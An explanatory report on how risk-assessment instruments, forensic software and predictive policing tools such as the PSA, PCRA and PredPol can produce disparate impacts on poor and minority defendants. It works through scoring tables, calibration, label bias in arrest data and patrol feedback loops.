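# How predictive and forensic software affects poor and minority defendants

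## The tools, where they enter a criminal case, and what disparate impact means

Police forces, courts and prisons use software to help decide where to patrol, whom to arrest, whom to hold before trial and when to release a prisoner. Predictive software uses records of past cases to estimate how likely it is that a crime will occur in a particular place, or that a person will miss court or be arrested again. Forensic software, such as facial recognition and DNA analysis programs, interprets evidence about who committed a crime or where it happened. Supporters expect decisions made with software to be more accurate and consistent than those people make unaided. Critics fear that it carries old inequalities into new decisions and harms poor people and racial and ethnic minorities.

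*An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026) sorts the tools by function and rates each for the chance of unequal effects. It rates individual risk scores and forecasts that direct police to places as high, and scheduling and similar office software as low. Because the ratings are based on each tool's design, data and use rather than measured outcomes, a high rating is a reason to look for harm but not evidence that harm occurred.

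### One case from patrol to parole

A hypothetical 21-year-old man with no savings lives in a US city. His city's police department has forecasting software that ranks blocks by expected car thefts, and commanders send patrols to the highest-ranked blocks. PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, was one such commercial product. Some cities also install gunshot detectors, which are networks of microphones that alert officers to a suspected shot.

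On one such patrol, an automated licence plate reader matches a parked car to a list of stolen vehicles. A petrol station camera has filmed the driver. A detective runs a frame through facial recognition software, which compares it with stored photographs and returns the most similar faces. The man's face is among them, and officers arrest him. In some departments, another program then drafts the incident report from body-camera audio. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Artificial Intelligence* project has examined this practice in a case study.

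He next goes before a judge for a bail hearing. He is still legally innocent, and the judge has roughly four choices, according to the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024): release with few or no conditions, release under supervision, release on payment of bail, or detention. Bail is money that a defendant pays or pledges as security for returning to court. If the judge requires payment up front and he cannot afford it, he stays in jail until his case ends. This is pretrial detention, and The Appeal's *Risk Assessment*, a journalistic guide to the tools, notes that it can lead to the loss of a job and make a conviction more likely.

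The judge may now see a score from a risk assessment instrument, a checklist or statistical model that estimates how likely a person is to miss a hearing (which courts call a failure to appear), be rearrested or be reconvicted. In research from about 2019 and 2020, Media Mobilizing Project's *National Tools* found that more than 60% of the US population lived in a jurisdiction with a pretrial instrument. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) had the widest reach, covering places with 56.3 million people. COMPAS, the commercial product at the centre of the best-known dispute over bias, was used pretrial in only 11 counties.

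Since the man cannot pay for a lawyer, the court appoints a public defender, who is paid by the state. Most US convictions come from guilty pleas, so the two of them will probably have to consider a prosecutor's offer of a lighter charge or sentence in return for a guilty plea. Their decision depends partly on forensic evidence, which includes the facial recognition result. There may also be a swab from the steering wheel with traces of several people's DNA, and a program's calculation of how strongly the mixture implicates him. If they refuse the offer, a jury may hear that calculation at trial.

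After a conviction, the sentencing judge may receive a new score, this time for the risk of reoffending, commonly from the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R) or COMPAS. Prison staff then use scores to choose a facility, a housing unit and a work or treatment programme. They need to know whether the prisoner will be violent in prison, but the Department of Justice found that most instruments used at this stage predict crime after release. A parole board may consult another score when deciding on early release, and the supervising officer may use one to set how often the released prisoner must report. Federal prisons have their own tool, PATTERN, which affects how much time a prisoner can earn off a sentence.

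### How a point score works

A typical instrument works the same way at every stage of a case where it is used. An official enters facts about the person, and the software gives each fact points and adds them up. A table converts the total into a score or a band such as "high", and a local rule attaches a recommendation to that result.

The PSA is a useful example because its weights are public. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed it from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *About the Public Safety Assessment*. That organisation now supports the courts that use the PSA, including the statewide systems of Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah. The tool's nine factors exclude race, ethnicity and geography, according to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), and they also omit income,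 work and housing.

The nine factors count toward three separate totals. The points below come from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). A misdemeanour is a lesser offence and a felony is a serious one. The row for any prior conviction combines two of the nine factors.

| Factor | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | – | 2 if 22 or younger | – |
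| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2, or 3 if also 20 or younger |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Any prior conviction | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
| Missed court in past two years | 2 for once, 4 for more | 1 for once, 2 for more | – |
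| Missed court longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| Maximum | 7 | 13 | 7 |

The score also depends on how each risk factor is defined. Utah State Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018) counts only the adult record. The copy of *PSA Scoring Grids* provided by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers counts a past sentence only if it was for 14 days or more.

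Suppose the man accused of the car theft has a pending shoplifting charge, one misdemeanour conviction, and one missed hearing last year. He has never served a sentence. He gets 4 points for failure to appear: 1 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed hearing. These convert to a score of 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. He gets 7 points for new arrest: 2 for his age, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed hearing. These convert to a score of 5. He gets 2 points for new violent arrest, below the 4 needed for a "violence flag". The arithmetic is simple, but Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbid scoring by hand, to avoid human error, and also forbid combining the three results into one.

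Each jurisdiction writes a grid that matches pairs of scores to levels of release; the scores themselves carry no recommendation. In the *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* from the Superior Court of Calaveras County, California, scores of 4 and 5 put the man on level 2 of 3, which means court reminders, telephone check-ins and any conditions specific to his case. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* places the same pair on risk level 4 of 5. If he were 23, his new-arrest score would drop to 4, which would move him down to level 1 in Calaveras but leave him at level 4 in New Orleans. A score's effect on a defendant therefore depends in good part on a table that local officials drew up.

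The judge can depart from the grid. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* says the grid should not cover detention, because state and federal law determine who is eligible for it. It also says the judge should consider the charge, the lawyers' arguments, and the person's work and housing. The judge can therefore consider facts at the hearing that the nine factors omit.

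*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reports that the weights appear to come from logistic regression, a decades-old method for estimating the probability *p* of a yes-or-no event. It fits the equation log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …, where each *x* is a factor and each *b* its weight. Raising *e* to the power *b* gives an odds ratio, the number by which the odds multiply when the factor is present. The developers apparently rounded these ratios to whole numbers to get the points.

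Most deployed instruments are similarly simple point scales or regressions. In their review of the field, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one real-world use of advanced machine learning, a system for Pennsylvania's parole board. That count may be a little low, because the Department of Justice cites work on PATTERN as an example of boosted regression, a machine learning method. Still, arguments about risk scores are mostly about which facts earn points and what outcome the points predict. Facial recognition differs because it relies on machine learning from images, and nobody can read its weights off a table.

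### Errors, base rates and calibration

Imagine that a parole agency scores 1,000 people on release and checks two years later whom the police have rearrested.

| | Rearrested | Not rearrested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored high | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Scored low | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of people for whom the predicted event occurs. Here, 400 of 1,000 people were rearrested, or 40%. The 200 high scorers in the top row who were not rearrested are false positives. The false positive rate is their share of everyone who was not rearrested, which is 200 of 600, or 33%. It is easy to confuse with the share of high scorers who were not rearrested, which is 200 of 500, or 40%. The 100 low scorers who were rearrested are false negatives. The false negative rate is their share of everyone who was rearrested, which is 100 of 400, or 25%.

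A tool is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the actual rates. If the tool gave the high group a 60% risk and the low group a 20% risk, it is calibrated, because the predicted outcome occurred for 300 of 500 people in the high group and 100 of 500 in the low group. A tool can be calibrated in one county but not in another. The Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research guide warns that when a court first adopts the PSA, nobody yet knows what success rate each score corresponds to locally. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that very few validation studies report calibration.

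Where to set the cut-off between high and low risk is a policy choice. A higher cut-off flags fewer people, which means fewer false positives but more false negatives. Researchers therefore often report the area under the curve (AUC), which does not depend on the cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who was rearrested has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In one systematic review, the AUCs from studies of six pretrial instruments ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, which is useful but leaves many errors. The Department of Justice notes that in one state's comparison of several tools, only about a sixth to a quarter of people with the highest possible score were later arrested for a violent offence.

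### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and predictive bias

Suppose a county puts everyone with a new-arrest score of 5 or 6 on an ankle monitor, and 30 of 100 Black defendants have such a score, compared with 15 of 100 white defendants.

If the software added a point for being Black, that would be disparate treatment, because the rule would use race itself. The PSA has no such rule. Disparate impact is a worse average outcome for one group under a rule that does not mention the group, regardless of intent. Putting monitors on 30 Black defendants and 15 white defendants is an example. A score has predictive bias if it corresponds to different rearrest rates in different groups. If police later rearrest 12 of the 30 Black defendants and 6 of the 15 white defendants, the rate is 40% in both groups and the score has no predictive bias at that level, though twice as many Black defendants still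 wear monitors. If police rearrest only 6 of the 30 Black defendants, or 20%, while the white rate stays at 40%, the score overstates the risk of Black defendants, and the tool has predictive bias as well as disparate impact.

Lawson, Narkewicz and Vincent (2024), in *Disparate Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments*, stress that a difference in average scores does not prove predictive bias. An unbiased instrument will also produce a difference if one group is more likely to reoffend or more likely to be caught. They also use "disparate impact" more narrowly, to mean a gap larger than the one that existed without the tool. In the county example, the tool would have narrowed the gap if judges without it would have ordered monitors for 40 Black and 15 white defendants, and widened it if they would have ordered them for 20 and 15. A critic who points to the remaining gap and a defender who points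 to the improvement may be using the same figures.

### Poverty and race as separate measurements

Poor and minority defendants overlap heavily in the United States, but they are different groups, and a tool can burden one without burdening the other. If Black and white defendants in a county are equally poor and a tool adds points for unstable housing, homeless defendants of both races would get worse scores, but a comparison by race would show no gap. Where police stop Black drivers of every income more often, Black defendants may build up longer records than white defendants who are just as poor.

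Money bail is the clearest example of disparate impact by wealth. If a court requires $1,000 up front, defendants who have the money are released and those who don't stay in jail, even if everyone in the county is the same race.

Research has mostly measured differences by race. All 21 articles that Lawson and colleagues reviewed compared racial or ethnic groups, so they do not show whether the instruments treat poor people worse. One exception is an experiment by Jennifer Skeem and colleagues, described in The Appeal. More than 300 judges read about a defendant who was relatively poor or relatively affluent, some with a risk assessment and some without, and chose between probation and incarceration. The risk information lowered the likelihood of incarceration by 15 percentage points for the affluent defendant and raised it by 15 points for the poor one. The cases were hypothetical, and the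 experiment provides no evidence about race because the descriptions varied only the defendant's wealth.

The imbalance exists partly because arrest and court files commonly record race but seldom record income. Researchers studying poverty therefore often use a proxy, such as whether the defendant had a public defender or how poor the defendant's neighbourhood is. These proxies are rough. Some residents of a poor neighbourhood have money, and in a segregated city, a defendant's neighbourhood may be a better indicator of race than of income.

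## Arrest records as a measure of crime

Courts have no complete record of crimes to use in predicting whether a defendant will commit another. Police and court files omit most offences because most crimes never reach the police. Those that do often go unsolved. *Bias In, Bias Out* (Mayson, 2019) cites FBI figures for 2017 in which police had made an arrest for only 45.6% of violent offences and 17.6% of property offences.

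### Arrests as input and as label

Risk scores use arrest data in two ways. First, some instruments give points for criminal history. The man in the car theft example received seven new-arrest points, four of them for a pending charge and a past conviction, both of which began with an arrest. Second, an arrest is usually the label, the recorded event that developers train a model to predict. The developers take old cases, look up whom police arrested again within a set period, and choose the weights that best separate those people from the rest.

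Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, use the term label bias for the problem that arises when a model is meant to predict criminal behaviour but learns from an imperfect measure of it, such as arrests. Comparisons between groups can mislead if the measurement error is larger in one group than in another.

Suppose a county releases 1,000 people in Northside and 1,000 in Southside, and 200 in each neighbourhood commit a new offence. Police patrol Northside more heavily and catch half of the offenders there, but only a quarter in Southside. The rearrest rate is then 10% in Northside and 5% in Southside. A model calibrated to rearrest in each neighbourhood will give the Northside group an average risk twice that of the Southside group. A researcher who checks the model against later arrests will find it accurate, even though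 the true rate of reoffending is 20% in both places.

The same difference affects people's existing records. Suppose 400 people in each neighbourhood had offended before, and police caught them at that neighbourhood's current rate.

| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| People released | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Offended in the past | 400 | 400 |
| Have an arrest on file | 200 | 100 |
| Reoffend after release | 200 | 200 |
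| Rearrested | 100 | 50 |

Twice as many people in Northside get a point for a prior arrest. If police also use arrest records to decide where to patrol, they can end up making more arrests there, which maintains the gap.

Confirming that this is what happened takes evidence from outside police files. The rearrest rates would again be 10% and 5% if police caught half of all offenders everywhere, and 200 people reoffended in Northside but only 100 in Southside. Criminologists call the explanation based on policing differential selection, and the one based on behaviour differential participation.

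### How far each label depends on police choices

Drug arrests depend heavily on police choices. A drug sale has no victim who calls for help, so police mostly find the sales they look for. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) cites figures showing that Black people make up an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users in the United States but 29% of drug arrests. According to research from Seattle described by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, police concentrated their resources in certain areas, which led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same. Even so, many instruments count any new arrest or conviction, including for drugs, according to *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018).

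Victims or witnesses often report violent crimes to the police, who then have less discretion over whether to make an arrest. Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, therefore treat violent arrest as the least biased measure available. They cite surveys in which about 60% of robbery victims describe their attackers as Black, which is close to the share in arrest data. People's own reports of serious and violent offending show similar racial differences.

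Cofone and Khern-am-nuai disagree, writing that they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate, and that reliable data exist only on arrests. But the victim surveys are such evidence, and they do not depend on whom police choose to arrest. The surveys cannot cover drug sales or murders, however, and victims may misidentify an attacker. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's case against arrest data is strong for drug offences but much weaker for robbery.

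Even for violent crime, arrests are an uneven measure of offending. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded from 2007 to 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, and police listed each person as Black or white. The table gives the share of incidents that led to an arrest.

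| Offence | White offender | Black offender |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

Most of the gap came from differences between places. In Memphis, where 89% of the simple assault offenders were Black, police made an arrest in 26% of cases. In and around Nashville, where 57% were Black, police made an arrest in 54%. Within each area, the arrest rates for Black and white offenders were similar. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes against Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. Either way, a model trained on violent rearrest could understate the risk of Black offenders relative to white ones, which is the opposite of the error with drugs.

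The data behind that finding cover only crimes known to the police, and they mostly count Hispanic people as white. Fogliato and colleagues also cite an analysis of cases in which a Black and a white person offended together, which found that police were slightly more likely to arrest the Black offender. About three-quarters of the recorded rapes led to no arrest, so a rearrest label will badly understate reoffending by sex offenders of any race.

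Using convictions instead of arrests as the label removes some mistaken arrests, but it still misses offenders whom police never caught, and it adds the effects of prosecutors' choices. MDRC's *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Pretrial Processes* (2024) found that disparities were common in charging decisions across the seven US jurisdictions it studied. A defendant held because he cannot pay bail may be convicted when a richer defendant would not have been, and that conviction can raise his score in the next case.

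Failure to appear depends much less on patrols than arrest does. It depends on the defendant's circumstances and on how the court defines a missed hearing, which Mayson notes varies by jurisdiction. Using one label for all missed hearings groups people who lacked transport, childcare or paid leave with people who fled the state.

### Criminal history in two federal studies

Skeem and Lowenkamp tested how much of the racial gap in scores comes from criminal history. They used the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which federal probation officers complete when someone begins community supervision. Its 15 items are worth up to 18 points. Nine of those points are for criminal history, including 3 for having seven or more prior arrests.

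One study matched Black people with white people of the same age, sex and type of offence, from an eligible pool of 48,475. The matched sample had 33,074 people, although the paper's abstract gives 34,794. Over a follow-up period of at least a year, police rearrested 31% of the Black group and 24% of the white group. For violent offences, the figures were 9% and 6%.

The PCRA showed little predictive bias. Its AUC for violent arrest was 0.72 for Black people and 0.75 for white people. Of those it rated moderate risk, 16% of Black people and 14% of white people were arrested for a violent offense, so the scores slightly overstated white risk. But Black people scored higher on average, at 7.37 compared with 6.23 for white people. Criminal history accounted for 66% of that difference, and employment and education for another 28%. Within criminal history, the number of prior arrests differed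 most between the races.

The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt has argued that criminal history has become a proxy for race. Skeem and Lowenkamp reply that it would be a proxy only if race were the real predictor and criminal history added nothing. In their data, criminal history predicted violent rearrest much better than race did. They call criminal history a mediator, meaning a variable through which an association runs, and estimate that it accounts for 76% of the association between race and violent rearrest. This is a good answer to the claim that a record merely stands in for race, but it does not explain why records differ by race.

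They also reject the suggestion that biased old records are simply predicting biased new arrests. They argue that criminal history predicted violent arrest about equally well for both races, and that the PCRA's items on matters such as work and drug use improved the prediction further. Neither finding rules out the suggestion, because both measure reoffending by arrests. Suppose a Northside resident has committed four offences and a Southside resident has committed eight. Police caught half of the offences in Northside and a quarter in Southside, so each person has two arrests. If the residents and the police behave as before, each person will have about two more. Past arrests will predict future arrests equally well in both neighbourhoods, even though the Southside resident commits twice as many crimes.

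Skeem and Lowenkamp's stronger point is that similar instruments also predict self-reported offences. This is evidence that the scores partly reflect behaviour, but it doesn't show that they do so equally well for each race.

Criminal history also matters when an officer, rather than a point scale, makes the recommendation. In federal courts, a pretrial officer interviews the defendant, checks records, completes a risk instrument and advises the judge on release or detention. *Place Matters* (Skeem, Montoya and Lowenkamp, 2022) found that judges' decisions matched that advice 87% of the time. *Understanding racial disparities in pretrial detention recommendations to shape policy reform* (2023), by the same researchers, analysed recommendations for 149,815 defendants in 81 districts and found that officers were 34% more likely to recommend detention for Black defendants than for white ones.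 This disparity has shrunk over the past two decades.

The researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a disparity each factor accounts for. Factors that official policy tells officers to consider accounted for up to 79% of the disparity. Criminal history alone accounted for about 70%, according to the University of California, Berkeley article *Policies, not 'bad apples,' are behind racial disparities in jail, say researchers* (Pohl, 2023). Some pretrial reports listed the same incident two or three times, or included matters as old as a speeding ticket from ten years earlier.

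Criminal history does not fully explain the disparities, which were largest in ambiguous cases, where officers had the most discretion. These included cases of defendants with little or no record. Because mediation analysis takes the record as given, the 70% includes differences in both offending and policing.

### When an extra input makes a score worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that, because of label bias, giving a model more information can make it worse. Developers often assume that more information can only help, because a model can give no weight to whatever is useless.

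In the Northside and Southside example, people with no arrest on file are more likely to be arrested later if they live in Northside, but less likely to reoffend. Northside has 800 such people, including 200 past offenders whom police never caught. Southside has 900, including 300 such offenders. If half of all past offenders reoffend and nobody else offends, 100 of the 800 in Northside reoffend (12.5%), compared with 150 of the 900 in Southside (17%). Police catch 50 of these reoffenders in Northside and about 38 in Southside, so 6% of the people with clean records in Northside are arrested, compared with 4% in Southside.

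A model that uses only the arrest record would predict average rearrest rates of 8.3% in Northside and 6.7% in Southside. If developers add neighbourhood as an input, the predictions become 10% and 5%, which makes the model better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime.

The general condition is as follows. Let *Y* be the true outcome, *Y*′ the recorded one, *X* the inputs already in the model and *Z* the proposed addition. If the model's prediction is linear in *Z*, and

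sign Cov(*Y*, *Z* | *X*) = −sign Cov(*Y*′, *Z* | *X*),

then leaving *Z* out gives a mean squared error for *Y* that is no higher, and usually lower. In words, the developers should omit an input if, among people who are otherwise alike, it goes with more arrests but less crime, or the reverse. Adding *Z* spreads the predictions further apart, which improves accuracy only if the spread follows the true outcome. If *Y*′ differs from *Y* only by random noise unrelated to the inputs, the usual advice holds and more information does no harm.

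Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then used 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large US county to compare two models. One predicted rearrest from age and past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Since nobody knows who actually reoffended, the researchers simulated reoffending under a range of assumptions. The simpler model predicted offending better when they assumed that, among people of the same age and record, those arrested in heavily policed districts offended less, while the larger model did better when they assumed that those people offended sufficiently more. The study shows that adding an input can make predictions of offending worse, but it does not show that adding neighbourhood does so in that county.

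Health care offers evidence with a measured outcome. Some US health systems choose patients for extra care with models that predict medical spending, which tends to be lower for Black patients than for equally sick white patients. A model with 128 inputs about current health found more of the patients who later had at least three chronic diseases than a model with 150 inputs, which included past spending and demographic facts. It also enrolled more Black patients. Criminal courts have no comparable measure of actual offending. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) offers a partial substitute by showing how to calculate the amount of label bias that would overturn a finding that an instrument is fair.

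### Prediction from an unequal past

Mayson argues that the problem is prediction itself, whether by a program or a judge. Predictions rely on past patterns continuing. If an event was more common among Black people in past cases, an accurate forecast will show it as more common among them in future ones. In 2017, the US arrest rate for Black people was at least twice the white rate in every category except drink-driving, liquor law violations and drunkenness. For murder and robbery it was about seven times as high. In her view, excluding inputs that correlate with race cannot remove such a difference without making the forecast less accurate. Returning to judges' intuition would not remove it either, because judges also reason from past cases, only less visibly.

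The work on label bias weakens part of this argument, because dropping an input can sometimes make a forecast both fairer and more accurate when the aim is to predict crime rather than arrest. But Mayson is right that developers cannot know when this has happened without knowing something about real offending rates.

Mayson's remedy depends on the source of the racial difference in arrests. If policing created it, courts should predict a better measure of crime or, if there is none, stop making the prediction. If behaviour really differs, she thinks hiding the difference would do harm. The instrument would miss more crimes by Black offenders, and since most crime takes place within racial groups, the victims would be disproportionately Black. Mayson takes no position on which explanation fits violent arrests, but she insists that a real difference would reflect segregation and poverty, not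 an innate tendency.

In *Place Matters*, Skeem and colleagues put more weight on real differences. They regard the risk of rearrest or flight as a legitimate reason to treat defendants differently. They argue that pretrial reform is poorly suited to removing inequalities that arise much earlier in life, and recommend early prevention programmes instead. Mayson would go further and have courts respond to high scores with support instead of restraint where possible.

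### A test for evidence that depends on injustice

Some philosophers think it can be wrong to act on a record even if it predicts crime accurately. Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, compare two imaginary systems for directing police. One sends patrols to places with a history of crime. The other waits for a report of a violent crime and then searches footage from cameras spread evenly across the city. Both may send officers mainly to minority neighbourhoods, but many people find the first less fair. The paper's explanation is that past crime predicts future crime in those places largely because segregation and disinvestment concentrated poverty there, whereas a camera would show who committed an offence even in a just society.

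The first step in their test is to identify the mechanism that makes a piece of evidence informative. If that mechanism is part of a structural injustice, such as housing segregation, the second step is to imagine a similar society without that injustice and ask whether the evidence would still be informative there. If not, the evidence fails the test, and officials should be more cautious about using it to punish or restrain anyone. The test concerns whether the evidence would still be a useful predictor, not whether the crime or the record would exist.

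Fingerprints and DNA pass the test, as do a recent run of break-ins on one block, when used to predict where burglars will strike next, and a defendant's stated intention to flee. Loi and colleagues think that prior arrests and convictions may well fail it, because discriminatory policing helped to create the records and the unjust conditions that led someone to offend may still be present. They criticise COMPAS and the PSA on similar grounds, though they wrongly imply that the PSA uses a defendant's address or job.

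Nobody can observe a just society, but Loi and colleagues argue that reasonable confidence about what would happen in one is enough. Eyewitnesses would still see suspects run away, for instance, but a postcode would probably stop predicting who repays a loan. Criminal history is a harder case. Some people offend repeatedly because of drink or a violent temper, and their records would probably remain informative in a fairer society. But a record might lose half its predictive value there, and a pass-or-fail test has no clear way to handle that.

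The test also treats help differently from punishment. Loi and colleagues argue that if poor patients do badly on a drug because they cannot get to follow-up appointments, a hospital should provide transport instead of withholding the drug. By the same reasoning, a court could use the record of a missed hearing to arrange a lift to the next one for a defendant without a car.

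## Software that directs police patrols

Police use their records to help decide where to patrol, and what officers record on those patrols informs later decisions. Place-based prediction software, like the program described earlier that ranked blocks by expected car thefts, automates part of this cycle. It bases its forecasts on past incidents, including those officers record on the patrols it recommends. A flaw in arrest data can therefore affect both where police look next and what a judge later reads in a defendant's file. Some forces also score named people, a practice the European Union has partly banned, but the products described here rank places.

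### From past incidents to patrol boxes

PredPol, released in 2011, became the best-known product of this kind. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) studied a US jurisdiction of more than a million people whose police used PredPol. The software divided the map into 500-by-500-foot squares, each about the size of a city block, and marked the 24 highest-ranked squares in each police district for each shift. Officers visited these squares between calls.

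The ranking uses only the type, time and place of past incidents. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the formula for a square's expected crime rate at time *t*:

λ(*t*) = μ + Σ θω exp(−ω(*t* − *tᵢ*))

Here μ is the square's long-run rate, and the sum runs over its past incidents, at times *tᵢ*. Each incident temporarily raises the expected rate. θ sets the size of the increase, and ω sets how quickly it fades. Seismologists model earthquake aftershocks in the same way. An ordinary hot-spot map is simpler and shows only where recent crimes were densest. Neither method uses race or income, but both forecast recorded incidents rather than crime itself.

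### Two districts with equal crime

Suppose two districts, Northside and Southside, have equal crime, but police have recorded 60 incidents in Northside and 40 in Southside. One officer covers both. Each morning the software sends the officer to one district at random, with odds proportional to each district's recorded incidents, so Northside starts with a 60% chance. The officer is equally likely to find a crime in either district. Each crime the officer finds adds one record to that district, and nobody else reports anything.

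Ensign and colleagues model this as an urn with 60 red balls and 40 black ones. Someone draws a ball and puts it back, and if the officer finds a crime that day, adds another ball of the same colour. The next find brings the total to 101. There is a 60% chance that it comes from Northside, so the district's expected share of the records is

0.6 × 61/101 + 0.4 × 60/101 = 60.6/101 = 0.6.

The same calculation holds after every later find, so the expected split stays at 60 to 40. Any single run can drift from this by chance. Northside's long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution with parameters 60 and 40, so it usually falls between 50% and 70%. Nothing moves the records towards the true split of 50 to 50. An officer who instead chose a district by tossing a coin each day would eventually discover that the two districts were equal.

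With equal crime, then, the original error persists but does not tend to grow. When crime rates differ, however, the gap in patrols keeps widening. If the officer finds a crime on 11% of visits to Northside and 10% of visits to Southside, all patrols eventually go to Northside. Ensign and colleagues' goal is to patrol in proportion to crime, which would send about 52% of patrols to Northside and 48% to Southside.

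If each district started with 50 records, it would typically take something like a trillion finds for Northside to hold 90% of the records. The process is much faster if the software discards old data, as PredPol did. Ensign and colleagues simulated an urn that lost about 1% of its balls each day, using estimated drug-crime rates for two areas of Oakland, California. Within 1,000 simulated days, nearly all patrols were going to the area with more crime, although its fair share was 57%.

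### When residents supply the data

Reports from residents weaken the loop because they arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. If residents of each district report 1,000 crimes, the 60 and 40 records become 1,060 and 1,040, and Northside's share falls to 50.5%.

Most departments' data mix crimes reported by the public with crimes police find themselves. Ensign and colleagues stress that including reported crimes does not remove the feedback loop, but by their own formula the remaining error can be small. If both kinds of data get equal weight and the crime rates are 11% and 10%, Northside gets 53.6% of patrols instead of the correct 52.4%. Of the two Oakland areas, the one with more crime gets 60% instead of 57%. But when they simulated PredPol itself on mixed data, it still seemed prone to runaway feedback.

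How often police rely on the public to report a crime, rather than discovering it themselves, depends on the type of crime. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites figures showing that victims or witnesses make about 80% of crime reports and police at the scene about 6%. Forecasts of burglaries, which victims tend to report, should be much less prone to the feedback loop than forecasts of drug offences, which police more often discover themselves.

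Reports have their own bias if some residents are less willing to call the police. Suppose crime is equal, but Northside residents report half of it and Southside residents a quarter. Recorded crime will settle at 67% in Northside and 33% in Southside, however police arrange their patrols. If Southside is poor and distrusts the police, its residents will get too little protection rather than too much police attention. In a simulation based on surveys in Bogotá, districts with low reporting got fewer predicted hot spots regardless of their actual crime (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*). *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) offers a way to flag areas whose reporting differs from that of similar areas, but a flag does not show how much crime is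 missing from the records.

For crimes that officers discover on their own, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding a larger share of the records from districts that police visit more often. If Northside gets 60% of visits and Southside 40%, the department would keep 40% of the records from Northside and 60% of those from Southside. Out of 100 records split 60 to 40, that leaves 24 from each. In simulations, this brought both the urn model and PredPol close to the true crime rates. The method works only if officers are equally good at finding crime in both districts, and it cannot correct for uneven reporting by residents.

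### Who lived in the predicted areas

The Oakland drug data came from an earlier simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, *To Predict and Serve?* (2016). They ran PredPol's published algorithm on the city's police records of drug crime and compared the results with an estimate, based on a national health survey, of where drug users lived. Estimated drug use was spread across the city, but the predictions concentrated on a few areas with many poor and non-white residents. The software would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. When Lum and Isaac assumed that patrols would uncover 20% more crime in the targeted areas, the algorithm predicted even more crime there.

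PredPol objected that it did not forecast drug crime. Lum responded in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, the human rights research group where she worked. She wrote that she and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys offer a check on police data, and that any model trained on skewed records would behave similarly. She is right about skewed records in general, but drug records are among the most skewed, so the result reveals little about the size of the problem for car theft. The simulation also could not show what officers would have done, because Oakland's police were not following these predictions.

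The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) analysed 5.9 million real PredPol predictions, which were made for 38 US police agencies between 2018 and 2021 and left unsecured online. It matched the predictions to census neighbourhoods of roughly 600 to 3,000 people. For each group, the table shows the number of jurisdictions, out of 38, where the group's share of the population was larger in the most-targeted neighbourhoods than in the whole jurisdiction.

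| Group | Jurisdictions, of 38 |
|---|---|
| Black or Latino residents combined | 32 |
| Black residents | 25 |
| Latino residents | 21 |
| White residents | 8 |
| Households with income up to $45,000 | 27 |
| Households with income above $200,000 | 8 |

The pattern was common but weak. In the typical jurisdiction, a neighbourhood's number of predictions had a correlation of 0.27 with its share of low-income households and 0.16 with its share of Black residents, where 1 is a perfect correlation. In places such as Farmers Branch, Texas, many predictions were for shopping-centre car parks in richer, whiter areas.

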